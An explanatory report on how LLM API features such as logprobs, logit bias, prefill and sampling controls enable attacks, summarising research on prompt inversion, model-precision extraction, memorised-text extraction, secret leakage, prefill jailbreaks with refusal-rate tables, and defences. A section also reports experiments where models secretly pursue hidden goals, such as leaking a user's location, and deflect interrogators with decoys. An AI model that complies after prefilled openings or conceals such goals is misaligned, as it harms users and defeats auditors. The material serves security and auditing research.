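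OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) says, also without giving a reason, that GPT-6 Astra doesn't support logprobs or custom temperature and top-p values. The 3 September entry presents this as something to consider when moving to the new model, which suggests that at least some earlier models accepted these settings. The 17 November entry for GPT-6.2 doesn't mention logprobs.

General documentation doesn't establish what a particular model accepts. OpenAI still explains how to set a logit bias on "supported Chat Completions models", but doesn't name them. Microsoft's API reference still includes logit bias and up to 20 logprobs, but doesn't list support by model. Liu and colleagues give the maximum on Azure as five logprobs. The Google and Anthropic rows below also come from their April 2026 comparison, which covers each company's API as a whole, so individual or newer models may differ.

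| Models | Logprobs | Logit bias | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4 | Top 20 | Accepted in 2024, without affecting logprobs | April 2026 for logprobs | Liu and colleagues |
| OpenAI o1 to o3-pro, on Azure | Not supported | Not supported | Models up to June 2025 | Microsoft |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | None | Not stated | April 2026 | Liu and colleagues |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | Not supported | Not stated | 3 September 2026 | OpenAI |
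| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Not stated | Not stated | 17 November 2026 | OpenAI |
| Google Gemini | Top 20 | Not stated | April 2026 | Liu and colleagues |
| Anthropic Claude | None | Not offered in 2024 | April 2026 for logprobs | Liu and colleagues |

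## What twenty log-probabilities reveal about a model and its prompt

Without logit bias, a customer can't pull other tokens into the returned list, so the same prompt always gives the same few scores. Twenty are too few for the last-layer attack, which needed thousands of logits per prompt. Some providers still returned that many in 2026, and the serving program vLLM can return any number, as Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) note in *What do your logits know?*

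### The number format behind the scores

Computers store numbers in formats that differ in how finely they divide the number line:

| Format | Bits | Gap between neighbouring values near 1 |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 0.0000001 |
| FP16 | 16 | 0.001 |
| BF16 | 16 | 0.008 |
| FP8 E4M3 | 8 | 0.125 |
| FP8 E5M2 | 8 | 0.25 |

The gap between adjacent values doubles whenever the numbers double in size. BF16 values are 1/256 apart between 0.5 and 1, and 1/64 apart between 2 and 4. Coarse formats make a model cheaper to run, and companies rarely disclose which formats they use. APIs usually return logprobs as 32-bit numbers, which hides the format of the logits. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, ICLR 2026) presents a way to recover it.

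Every logprob from one prediction is a logit minus the same constant $w$, the logarithm of the softmax sum. The server calculates $w$ in 32-bit precision, so subtracting it moves the logits off the coarse grid of values that their format allows. Adding $w$ back would return them all to the grid. The attacker doesn't know $w$, but the first logit must be on the grid. A 16-bit format has at most 65,536 values, and each implies one possible $w$. The attacker adds each candidate to the other logprobs and discards it if any result is off the grid. The search starts with the coarsest format and stops at the first one with a surviving candidate. If no candidate survives in any of these formats, the attacker concludes that the logits are in FP32. This search takes milliseconds, while trying every 32-bit value of $w$ would take hours.

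The web version of the paper, *precision extraction*, gives five logprobs for which the constant is 3.137399:

| Token | Logprob | Logprob plus constant | As a BF16 value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line break | −1.012399 | 2.125 | 136/64 |
| "I" | −2.371774 | 0.765625 | 196/256 |
| Space | −2.828806 | 0.308594 | 158/512 |
| "You" | −3.793649 | −0.65625 | −168/256 |
| "It" | −4.059275 | −0.921875 | −236/256 |

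If the attacker guesses that the first logit is 4, the constant would be 5.012399 and the third logit would be 2.1836. That falls between the BF16 values 2.1719 and 2.1875, so the guess is wrong. No constant puts all five numbers on either FP8 grid. Adding 1/64 to the constant that fits BF16 gives another that fits, so the attacker can identify the format from this search but not the exact logits.

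With 20 logprobs, the chance of mistaking BF16 for FP8 is around one in $10^{30}$. The two FP8 formats, E4M3 and E5M2, are harder to tell apart. Zhang and colleagues rounded a small open model's logits to each format and ran 100 prompts, and the search misidentified E4M3 as E5M2 in 11% of cases. In one of these, the true logits included 1.625, 0.625, −0.75 and −1. Adding 1.375 turns them into 3, 2, 0.625 and 0.375, which are all valid in E5M2. More prompts usually resolve the ambiguity.

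They then sent 100 simple prompts to each of ten commercial models. For each model, all the prompts pointed to the same format, apart from three with GPT-4o and two with GPT-4.1 nano:

| Format found | OpenAI models | Google models |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite |
| BF16 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions | None |

The BF16 results are stronger evidence than the FP32 ones, because the method reports FP32 whenever no coarser format fits. A server that rescales BF16 logits in 32-bit arithmetic before the softmax would look the same as one that used FP32 throughout. OpenAI's apparent switch between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o could therefore be a change in that rescaling step. The format of the logits also doesn't reveal how the rest of the model stores its numbers.

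Zhang and colleagues consider this a minor leak. It could help customers notice that a provider has quietly moved a model to a cheaper setup. A provider can block the method by adding a little random noise to the logprobs.

### What a one-word answer reveals about an image

Top-20 scores also carry information about the input. Fedzechkina and colleagues showed three open vision-language models computer-drawn scenes of three to ten objects. They asked for one-word answers to questions such as whether the image contained a blue sphere. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict other facts about the image from the model's scores for that one word.

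For comparison, they trained probes on the hidden states inside the model. To imitate a commercial API, they also hid all but the top 20 logits of each response and replaced the hidden ones with the lowest visible value. These are the accuracies for Qwen3-VL-8B, where the fourth column uses twice as many logits as the model has layers:

| What the probe predicts | Guessing | Best hidden state | About 70 logits | Top 20 only |
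|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of noise added to the image | 33% | 100% | 98% | 83% |
| Colour of the object asked about | 12% | 85% | 85% | 48% |
| Its material | 50% | 84% | 71% | 61% |
| Its size | 50% | 89% | 81% | 67% |
| Whether a photo contains a person | 50% | 94% | 73% | 58% |

The colour row overstates the leak, because many questions named the colour. Probes did better on attributes that the question mentioned, though they also beat guessing on those it left out. The last row is a cleaner test because it uses a separate set of ordinary photographs, with questions that were never about people. With the top 20 logits, the probes reached 58% for this model and 62% and 58% for the other two. The signal is real but weak, and these logits lack much of the information in the hidden states.

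The attack doesn't need much data. On two of the tasks with drawn scenes, a probe that Fedzechkina and colleagues trained on as few as 100 queries did better than guessing, and accuracy began to level off at around 5,000 queries. The attacker must know the right answers for the training images, but can then apply the probe to a single response about a new image.

The leak matters when someone can see the scores but not the image, for example because an application publishes its model's confidence. Whoever uploaded the image already knows what is in it. The leak could also matter in distillation, since a student model trained to match the scores may learn associations that the teacher's answers don't show.

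### Rebuilding a hidden prompt

Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) asked in *Language Model Inversion* whether next-token probabilities are enough to reconstruct a prompt that the user can't see. They first replaced one word with a synonym in each of 100 Wikipedia passages. The model's probabilities changed even when the word was far from the end of the passage. Much of the difference was in unlikely tokens, which have little effect on what the model writes.

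They then trained a second model, the inverter, on 2.3 million prompts paired with the probabilities that Llama 2 7B gave after each. The inverter took in all 32,000 probabilities for one position and generated a guess at the prompt. It recovered 27% of unseen prompts exactly, and 23% for the chat version of Llama 2. Many of the wrong guesses were close to the original prompt. For example, when the prompt was a question about Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* and the Nobel Prize, the inverter produced one about Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer. An inverter trained on the model's replies instead of its probabilities recovered no prompts exactly.

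A top-20 list isn't enough for this attack. Morris and colleagues found that reconstruction was poor unless they kept almost all of the distribution. They also gave GPT-4 examples of likely next tokens and the prompts that produced them, but it never recovered a new prompt exactly. To get complete distributions from a restricted API, they proposed using logit bias to search for each token's probability, one token at a time.

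*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* cut the number of scores needed by using the property behind the last-layer attack, which is that a model's logits can vary in only as many directions as its hidden state has numbers. In the four-token model from that attack, the hidden state (2, 1) gave logits of 2 for "red", 1 for "blue", 3 for "green" and 1 for "grey". Subtracting the logit for "grey" from the others leaves 1 for "red", 0 for "blue" and 2 for "green". The value for "red" always equals the second number in the hidden state, and the value for "blue" always equals twice the second number minus the first. These two values therefore determine the hidden state, and the value for "green" adds no information.

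In general, for a model of width $D$, choose $D$ tokens and subtract the logprob of one further token from each of theirs. The resulting list is

$$(\log P_1 - \log P_r,\; \ldots,\; \log P_D - \log P_r) = A\,h$$

where $P_r$ is the probability of the reference token, $h$ is the hidden state and $A$ is a fixed matrix. Unless the chosen tokens happen to duplicate one another's information, the list contains everything in $h$. The attacker doesn't need to know $A$, because the inverter learns to work with the transformed values. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this takes about 4,600 logprobs per position instead of 100,277.

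The savings make it practical to use many positions of the reply, and later positions help because models tend to echo their prompts. In one example, the inverter recovered "afraid" only once the reply had reached the word "fear". The method, called PILS, achieved these exact recovery rates on Llama 2 Chat, using up to 64 positions:

| Hidden prompts | Best earlier method | PILS |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 23% | 51% |
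| Coding requests | 17% | 60% |
| Conversations about helpfulness and harm | 7% | 13% |

With one position, PILS recovered 24% of the general instructions, about the same as the 2023 method, so nearly all of its improvement on those prompts came from reading more of the reply.

System prompts were much harder to reconstruct. On two collections of them, the reconstructions had a word overlap with the originals of 38% and 34%, using a score that penalizes both missing and extra words. Training the inverter further on 50 examples from each collection raised the scores to 51% and 44%. An attacker would learn something about the subject of the instructions but would rarely get the wording.

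The attack also needs more data than the 4,600 figure implies, because the inverter has to be trained on the target's scores. The researchers could collect these freely from open models, but two million prompts with 16 positions each would take about 147 billion logprobs from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training on one model and attacking another avoids this but works less well. On Mistral 7B, an inverter trained on Llama 2 reached an overlap of 38% on general instructions, while an earlier method that used only text reached 61%.

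Morris and colleagues concluded that the only foolproof protection was to return text alone at temperature zero. But temperature zero also gives an attacker with logit bias the stable answers that the search needs, so the API would have to remove logit bias too. Even then the protection isn't foolproof, because the text-only method exactly recovered 21% of the general instructions to Llama 2 Chat. Its 17% on coding requests is the earlier best result shown in the table.

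### How API settings change the risk of leaking training data

Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word. Liu and colleagues, who measure security by the number of queries an ideal attacker needs, calculated how much control over sampling could help. Suppose the next token of a protected passage ranks third. The attacker sets top-k to 3 and raises the temperature until all three tokens are almost equally likely, which gives the right one a probability of nearly 1/3. In the "yes", "no" and "maybe" example, that raises "maybe" from 0.090 to 0.333. If $r_t$ is the rank of the passage's token at position $t$, the chance of producing all $l$ tokens in one attempt is at most

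$$p = \prod_{t=1}^{l} \frac{1}{r_t}$$

and the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is at most $1-(1-p)^n$.

If 48 tokens in a 50-token passage rank first, one ranks second and one ranks third, the limit is a probability of 1/6, or about six attempts. Ordinary sampling would take about 7,000 attempts if each first-ranked token had a probability of 0.9 and the other two had probabilities of 0.245 and 0.090.

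No real attacker could do this well, because choosing the right top-k at each position requires already knowing the passage. The formula gives a provider a worst case to plan for. When the API returns $m$ scores per position, Liu and colleagues apply the $1/r_t$ limit only to tokens ranked in the top $m$ and use the model's ordinary probability for the rest, so returning fewer scores lowers the estimated risk.

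The tests used open models and passages from books. With Llama 3.1 8B, an ideal attacker could extract 20% of passages within $2^{32}$ queries, or about 4.3 billion. The share fell to 0.4% for a version trained to follow instructions and avoid copying, and adding API limits lowered it to 0.03%. In this comparison, training reduced extraction more than the API limits did, but the two worked well together.

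A fixed sampling rule can also limit how many passages an attacker can extract. In tests on web text, sampling from the top 40 tokens never extracted more than about 1.5% of passages, even with 100,000 attempts, because a passage cannot be produced if any of its tokens ranks below 40th. Hiding scores does not protect a passage whose tokens all rank first, because greedy decoding produces it in one query.

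Liu and colleagues also warn against substituting membership inference or differential privacy for this measurement. Both concern how much a record's presence in the training data changes the model, but a famous passage may be easy to extract even if one more copy of it made no difference to the model.

### Secrets that leak through text alone

An observer who has the model's weights can calculate the scores without the API returning them. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) put a four-digit PIN in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, told the model not to reveal it, and asked for ten random even numbers. The PIN slightly changed the probabilities of the numbers the model generated.

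The attacker knows the wording of the prompt but not the PIN. For each candidate, they insert it into the prompt and calculate how likely the model would have been to write the observed list. The score of candidate $s$ for a list of $T$ tokens is

$$\ell(y; s) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid \text{prompt with } s,\; y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

The attacker adds up each candidate PIN's scores across several lists and picks the PIN with the highest total. The PIN needs to have only a small effect on each list, as the bits-per-query rule would predict. If the true PIN made each list 20% more likely than another candidate did, it would make 20 lists together about 38 times as likely.

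Bhardwaj and colleagues first tested five prompts, four with different PINs and one without a PIN. They identified the right prompt from a single list 77.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They then discarded every list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits, or a number differing from it in one digit. Accuracy stayed above 73%, so copying explained little of the result.

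They then searched all 10,000 PINs for each of 50 new secrets, using about 20 filtered lists per secret. They recovered 24 exactly, and 36 were among their top five guesses. An attacker allowed five login attempts would therefore have guessed most of these PINs.

Stronger secrecy instructions reduced the leak but didn't stop it. In the five-way test, accuracy fell from 79.2% to 60.0% with an instruction not to let the password affect the numbers, and to 44.0% with a warning of an audit for leakage. When the researchers asked for numbers from 1 to 10, the lists were nearly identical for every PIN, and accuracy fell to chance.

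The attack was weaker on other models. In a test with six PINs, Bhardwaj and colleagues recovered one exactly from Phi-3.5-Mini and none from OLMo-2-7B. Scoring Qwen's lists with either model worked less well than scoring them with Qwen itself, so an attacker needs the weights of the model that wrote the text. The experiments covered only PINs and lists of numbers. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend keeping credentials out of any context that produces visible random text.

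This attack doesn't work on a model with private weights unless the API offers another way to score a given text, as OpenAI's did when it allowed echo and logprobs together. An API with prefill and logprobs might also allow the attack, since an attacker could supply the start of a list and read the next token's log-probability, as long as that token was in the top 20.

### Which leaks end without logprobs

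If an API removed logprobs but kept logit bias, an attacker could still find the number format. The precision search needs only the gaps between logits, and repeated halving finds each gap to within 0.00001 in about 24 queries. Nineteen gaps would take roughly 450 queries, provided the server's scores don't drift. Prompt inversion would also remain possible. At the rate Carlini and colleagues achieved without logprobs, it would take about 17,000 queries per position for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

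Without logit bias, an attacker has to estimate probabilities by sampling replies repeatedly. In the five-token BF16 example, measuring the last logprob to within 0.0005 would take about 230 million samples, which makes the precision search impractical. Coarser information is easier to recover, because an attacker can estimate the probabilities of common tokens from far fewer samples.

| Leak | If the API returns only text and doesn't accept logit bias |
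|---|---|
| Number format of the logits | Ends in practice |
| Image attributes in the top scores | Weakens, since repeated replies reveal only the likelier tokens |
| Hidden prompts, from complete distributions | Ends in practice, but recovery from text continues |
| Memorized training passages | Continues, with less help in choosing settings |
| Secrets in context, from random text | Continues for anyone who has the weights |

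## Anthropic's removal of assistant-message prefill in 2026

Anthropic's API never offered logit bias, but it accepted prefill, which gave users direct control over how a reply began. Anthropic started to withdraw prefill in February 2026.

### What prefill was for

A shop's software might send Claude a product description and need the name and price back as JSON, a text format that programs can read. If the model writes a sentence before the data, the software will fail to read the reply. With prefill, the developer starts the reply with an opening brace, `{`. Every JSON object starts with a brace, so the model will most likely continue with the rest of the object. The software then adds the brace back to the start of the returned text and reads the result.

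Anthropic recommended this in its original guide, along with starting the reply with a character's name to keep the model in role. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists three more uses for prefill: resuming an interrupted reply, repeating reminders in long conversations, and avoiding unnecessary refusals.

Prefill fixed the first characters of a response but didn't guarantee its format, since the model could still leave out a field or add a comment after the closing brace. It also didn't work with extended thinking, in which Claude writes a reasoning trace before its answer, as Anthropic noted before the removal.

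### How an opening can prevent a refusal

Each token depends on the prompt and on the reply so far, so the probability of a complete reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a product:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid x,\; y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Prefill sets the first few tokens of the response, so their probabilities no longer matter. Suppose a model opens its response to a certain harmful request with a refusal 99% of the time and with agreement 1% of the time. Once it has agreed, it goes on to comply 95% of the time. The chance that it complies is 0.01 × 0.95, or 0.95%, so an attacker who kept resending the request would need about 105 attempts on average. If the attacker prefills the agreement, the chance rises to 95%.

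Real models behave much like this. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, gave six open models harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, with and without a short prefill that agreed to help:

| Model | Parameters | Refusals without prefill | Refusals with prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 100% | 3% |
| SmolLM2 | 1.7 billion | 63% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 98% | 5% |
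| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 98% | 24% |
| Phi-3-medium | 14 billion | 100% | 15% |

Kwon counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which could count harmless evasions as compliance. In a separate check of the smallest model's replies, 94% of the non-refusals contained coherent harmful content. Six wordings of the prefill left between 0% and 37% of refusals in place, and most left no more than 7%.

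The model's hidden state still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones when the prefill makes the model comply. Kwon trained a simple classifier on the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The requests that the smallest model complied with had an average harmfulness score of 0.975, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests. The prefill comes after the prompt, so it can't change the hidden state there. With a weaker prefill, the model still refused 41 of 70 requests, and the harmfulness score predicted which ones somewhat better than chance.

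To find where the refusal fails, Kwon added the internal signal for harm back at chosen positions across the prefill and the next 18 tokens. Restoring the signal in the first half of this range brought refusals back to 42%, about the same as restoring it throughout. Restoring it in the second half produced only 6% refusals, even at twice the strength. Some of the recovery probably comes from disrupting the model rather than restoring the harm signal, because a random signal of equal size produced 14% refusals in a similar test.

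Kwon also tested a base model and blocked the early part of its reply from drawing on the prefill. Harmful continuations fell from 64% to 25%, while an equally large block elsewhere left them at 64%. The base model had no safety training, and so no trained refusal for the prefill to suppress, so most of the effect must come from the model's ordinary tendency to continue a text as it began. The same tendency leads a model to write JSON after an opening brace. A provider could keep some of the benign uses of prefill by accepting only a fixed list of openings, but customers could no longer write their own.

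Longer prefills are more effective at eliciting harmful behaviour. In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) tested three small open models on three sets of harmful requests. The models produced the harmful behaviour for 0% to 10% of requests without prefill, 54% to 89% with a short prefill, and 83% to 94% with a 500-token prefill. As the prefill got longer, the model's internal signal for refusal faded to the level seen with harmless requests. The signal for harm also weakened but remained detectable.

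Neither study tested Claude, so these rates don't show how much harmful output prefill produced through Anthropic's API.

### The removal and Anthropic's stated reason

Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record the change model by model. Requests that use a withdrawn feature return a 400 error, the standard web code for an invalid request:

| Date in 2026 | Models | Withdrawn feature in the entry |
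|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Prefill |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Prefill |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Forced tool use |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | Forced tool use |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Forced tool use |
| 7 October | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Prefill |

The February entry for Claude Sonnet 4.6 doesn't mention prefill, but according to Anthropic's prompting guide, the 4.6 models and Claude Mythos Preview were the first to drop support for it. Claude Haiku 5.5 also rejects the sampling controls. Older models still accept prefill, but by November the guide listed only one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, as current.

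The only reason given in the guide is that models have become capable enough, and good enough at following instructions, that most tasks that used prefill no longer need it. This explains why many customers can manage without prefill, but not why the API stopped accepting it. Neither the guide nor the release notes mention jailbreaks or any other security concern in connection with the removal, so the attack results above aren't evidence of Anthropic's motive. Anthropic does give a security reason, illicit distillation, for its checks on returned thinking blocks.

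Without prefill, customers can't write the beginning of the model's next reply, but they can still supply earlier assistant messages in a conversation, including ones the model never wrote.

### Broken software

In *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, the developer ProAndMax complained that there had been no deprecation period, the usual warning time before a feature is removed. ProAndMax published a wrapper that replaces each prefill with a system prompt instruction to start the reply with the same text. The wrapper lets old code run again, but the model can still start its reply differently.

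The change also affected people who hadn't written the prefill themselves. In a forum thread on *Discourse AI*, a user reported getting the error after switching a chatbot from Claude 4.5 to 4.6. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) describes silent failures and malformed requests when a conversation ended with an assistant message. Agno, which makes a framework for building AI agents, released a fix in April that adds a user message to the end of such conversations. As late as June, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity posted the same error in *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable* and estimated that more than 70% of requests failed. These are individual complaints and one software fix, so they don't show how common the problems were.

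### What the replacements can't do

Anthropic suggests a substitute for each use of prefill:

| Use | Suggested replacement | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | Structured outputs | Only some schemas work, and a refusal can break the format |
| Skipping a preamble | An instruction, or deleting the preamble afterwards | The model may still write one |
| Resuming a reply | Quoting its ending in a user message and asking for the rest | The model may repeat or reword the text |
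| Refreshing reminders | Putting them in the user's message, or supplying them through tools | The model reads them as input, not as its own words |
| Avoiding unnecessary refusals | A clearer request | The model decides whether to answer |

Structured outputs are the strongest of these. The customer supplies a schema listing the fields and the type of data in each. The server turns the schema into a grammar and, at every step, allows only tokens that fit. In the shop example, the schema could require a name as text and a price as a number, so the reply couldn't leave either out. Structured outputs do more for this purpose than prefill did. They left beta on 29 January 2026, a week before Claude Opus 4.6 came out.

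Anthropic's *Structured outputs* also lists limitations. The API doesn't support minimum or maximum values, so a schema can require a price to be a number but can't require it to be positive. It also doesn't support text length limits or recursive schemas, which a developer might want for comment threads with nested replies. The API rejects requests that combine JSON output with citations. If the reply reaches its length limit, the JSON may be incomplete.

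Unlike prefilling an opening brace, using a schema adds delay and extra tokens. The first request with a new schema takes longer because the server has to build the grammar, which it then stores for 24 hours after the last use. The API also adds a hidden instruction about the format, and the customer pays for those tokens.

A prefilled brace made a refusal a less natural continuation. With structured outputs, a refusal takes precedence over the schema, so the customer's program has to check whether the model refused before reading the data.

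Amazon's cloud service Bedrock offers structured outputs only through an older integration that covers models up to Claude Opus 4.6, so Bedrock customers who use Claude Haiku 5.5 have neither prefill nor structured outputs. Structured outputs produce only JSON, so customers who want XML or a particular style of prose also have to rely on instructions.

### The end of forced tool use

A tool is a function in the customer's software. The model calls it by writing its name and inputs, and the software then runs it. Until September 2026, customers using any Claude model that supported tools could normally choose, in each request, to let the model decide whether to call a tool, forbid it from calling any, require it to call some tool, or require it to call a particular one.

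Developers could also control the form of a reply by forcing the model to call a tool. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* gives the example of a tool that records a summary of a document. Forcing the model to call it ensured that the summary came in a named field instead of a conversational paragraph. Claude Fable 5 still allowed forced tool calls, but Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 return an error if a request tries to force one.

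Anthropic now tells developers to name the tool in the prompt and to turn on strict tool use, which makes the tool's inputs match the schema. Strict mode applies only if the model calls the tool, so a developer who needs a call every time has to check for one and retry if it's missing. Organizations that manage their own encryption keys can't use strict mode on the Fable models, so they have only the instruction in the prompt.

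For classification, Anthropic's prompting guide suggests replacing prefill with either structured outputs or a tool whose input must be one of the valid labels. On models without forced tool use, the tool no longer guarantees a label, because the model can answer in ordinary text.

The migration guide and the release notes give no reason for ending forced tool use. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes the error and the replacements but gives no reason for the change either.

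### Prefill as an auditing tool

Prefill can help an attacker get past a refusal, but it can also help an auditor uncover a model's lie. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) gave models an ordinary task and a second one to keep secret. For example, one model had to book flights for a conference while secretly favoring one expensive airline. Another had to plan a day trip while secretly sharing the user's location with an outside email address.

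Afterwards, they questioned the models about their goals. They divided each secret into three details and counted a detail as recovered if it came up in at least half of ten interrogations. They compared plain questioning with two kinds of prefill. One put an invented confession in an earlier assistant reply, and the other started the current reply with words that led into a confession:

| Model | Questions only | Invented earlier reply | Prefilled opening |
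|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Up to 40% | Up to 71% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | Not available |

Claude revealed some details without any prefill, which explains part of the difference. The perfect score was also easy to lower. When Li and colleagues gave Claude a harmless decoy goal to mention if it came under suspicion, the share of true details recovered fell by 40% to 48% on three of the four tasks. Claude mentioned the decoy in at least 97% of interrogations and often invented details about it. A prefilled confession also presupposes a secret, so an auditor would need to check what the same prefill produces from a model without one.

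Their main method was to fine-tune GPT-4.1 to admit factual mistakes, which also made it more likely to admit hidden goals. The fine-tuned model revealed 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task, and the decoy made no difference on three of the four tasks. This method needs fine-tuning access but not prefill. Li and colleagues couldn't compare the two methods directly, because OpenAI's API allowed fine-tuning but not prefilled openings, while Anthropic's allowed the reverse.

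Through the public API, outside researchers can still run the prefill test on older models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, but not on the 4.6 models or their successors. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 in June 2026, though researchers can apply for continued access. On the newer models, researchers can still put invented replies earlier in a conversation, but this method was weaker than prefill. Anthropic holds the weights and can still run the prefill test itself.

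### Open-weight models

Someone who runs a downloaded model controls the software that assembles the conversation, so they can put any text at the start of a reply. The developer of an open-weight model therefore can't prevent prefill and has to make the model resist it.

Ordinary safety training doesn't achieve this. Phi-3-medium, which Kwon describes as heavily safety-trained, went from refusing every request to refusing 15%. Some researchers have trained models specifically to recover after a harmful opening. This training has to overcome the model's general tendency to continue a text, even hundreds of tokens into a reply. Its advantage is that everyone who downloads the model gets the protection in the weights, though someone with the weights could still try to undo it with further training.

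Yang and colleagues mention recovery training but didn't include it in their comparison. Their own defence, J-Anchor, works while the model is running and doesn't change the weights. It measures the refusal and harm signals just before the reply begins. If these indicate a likely harmful request, it keeps restoring the refusal signal as the model processes the prefill and writes its continuation. J-Anchor adjusts several directions across many layers and sets their strength separately for each request, whereas Kwon's attempt to restore refusals used a single direction at one layer.

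They also tested two versions of an earlier defence, Any-Depth Alignment (ADA), which inserts the marker that opens the assistant's turn again partway through a reply, to prompt a new safety assessment. In each cell below, the first number is the share of attacks that succeeded with a 500-token prefill, and the second is the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the model refused:

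| Defence | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% / 7.6% | 92.3% / 12.0% | 91.7% / 6.0% |
| ADA-RK | 6.4% / 40.8% | 0.3% / 37.6% | 0.0% / 48.0% |
| ADA-LP | 0.3% / 8.4% | 8.9% / 60.4% | 1.3% / 40.8% |
| J-Anchor | 0.3% / 7.6% | 0.0% / 16.0% | 0.0% / 6.4% |

J-Anchor worked less well on a fourth model, Qwen3-8B, where 11.5% of the long attacks still succeeded. It also depends on correctly identifying which requests to act on. When Yang and colleagues applied it to every request on Qwen3.5, accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 87% to 43%.

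A company that hosts an open-weight model for others could use J-Anchor and still offer prefill. J-Anchor doesn't protect against people who run the model themselves, because they can leave it out. The refusal rates for harmless requests come from tests without prefill, so they don't show how often J-Anchor would interrupt a customer who prefilled a reply for an ordinary reason.

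## The withdrawal of temperature, top-p and top-k

Anthropic removed control over sampling in Claude Opus 4.7, ten weeks after it removed prefill in Claude Opus 4.6. The API now returns an error if a request to Opus 4.7 sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. OpenAI had removed control over temperature and top-p in its reasoning models in 2024. Sampling controls return no scores, but an attacker who can send the same prompt many times can use them to measure probabilities that the API hides.

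### Estimating probabilities by counting

If a token has probability $p$ and the attacker draws $n$ replies, the share of replies with that token estimates $p$ with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a token with probability $p = 0.5$, 10,000 draws estimate that probability with a standard error of 0.005, and each further decimal place takes 100 times as many draws. Rare tokens are harder to measure because they may not appear in the sample. The chance of seeing a token at least once in $n$ draws is $1-(1-p)^n$, which for a one-in-a-million token reaches 95% after about 3 million draws.

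Logit bias reduces the number of draws needed. A bias of 10 multiplies a token's odds by about 22,000, which raises the one-in-a-million token's probability to about 2%, so roughly 140 draws give the same 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With 10,000 biased draws, the attacker can divide the estimated odds by 22,000 to recover the original probability with a relative standard error of about 7%. Without the bias, the same precision would take about 210 million draws.

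Raising the temperature also makes rare tokens more likely, but less selectively. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities, so a token that was a million times less likely than the top one becomes a thousand times less likely. Every other rare token also becomes more likely and takes up some of the same draws.

Top-p lets an attacker measure a token's probability more exactly. In the example with "yes" at 0.665, "no" at 0.245 and "maybe" at 0.090, a top-p of 0.66 keeps only "yes". At 0.67, "yes" alone no longer reaches the threshold, so the server also keeps "no", which then appears in 27% of replies. A binary search for the top-p value at which "no" first appears finds the probability of "yes" to within 0.001 in ten steps. With 20 draws per step, "no" will almost always appear if the server has kept it. The search therefore takes at most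 200 draws, while estimating the probability by counting "yes" at ordinary settings takes about 220,000 for a standard error of 0.001. The search needs stable scores and works less well if the second token is rare. Carlini and colleagues' warning about temperature and top-k therefore seems to apply to top-p too.

Liu and colleagues calculated that control over sampling can help an attacker extract memorized text. Unusual sampling settings and repeated attempts have also weakened models' refusals.

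### Stealing a product's decoding settings

In 2023, many start-ups sold writing tools built on another company's model, with sampling settings tuned to the task. Naseh, Krishna and colleagues argued in *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023) that these settings were worth stealing because automatic measures of text quality are poor, so companies have to pay people to compare outputs. In their example, 20 workers each rate 100 paragraphs from each of nine configurations at $3.50 a paragraph, for a total of $63,000.

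The attack compares the model's own probabilities, $p_1$ and $p_2$, for its two likeliest tokens with the frequencies of those tokens in the product's replies, $p'_1$ and $p'_2$. A temperature of $T$ divides every gap between logits by $T$, so

$$T = \frac{\ln(p_1/p_2)}{\ln(p'_1/p'_2)}$$

In the three-token example, the numerator is 1. If the product answers "yes" 86.7% of the time and "no" 11.7% of the time, the denominator is 2 and the temperature is 0.5. Top-k and top-p don't affect the result, because they rescale both tokens' probabilities by the same factor.

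The other settings take further steps:

- Identical replies to a repeated prompt point to greedy decoding or beam search, a method that keeps several candidate texts and returns the likeliest. Asking for one more token at a time separates the two, because beam search can change its earlier words. In one case, "doors to the public" became "doors for the first time".
- If the number of different next tokens is the same for several prompts, the product uses top-k, and that number is $k$.
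- Otherwise, after correcting for temperature, the attacker divides $p_1$ by $p'_1$. The result is the total probability of the tokens that the server kept, which is close to the top-p setting.

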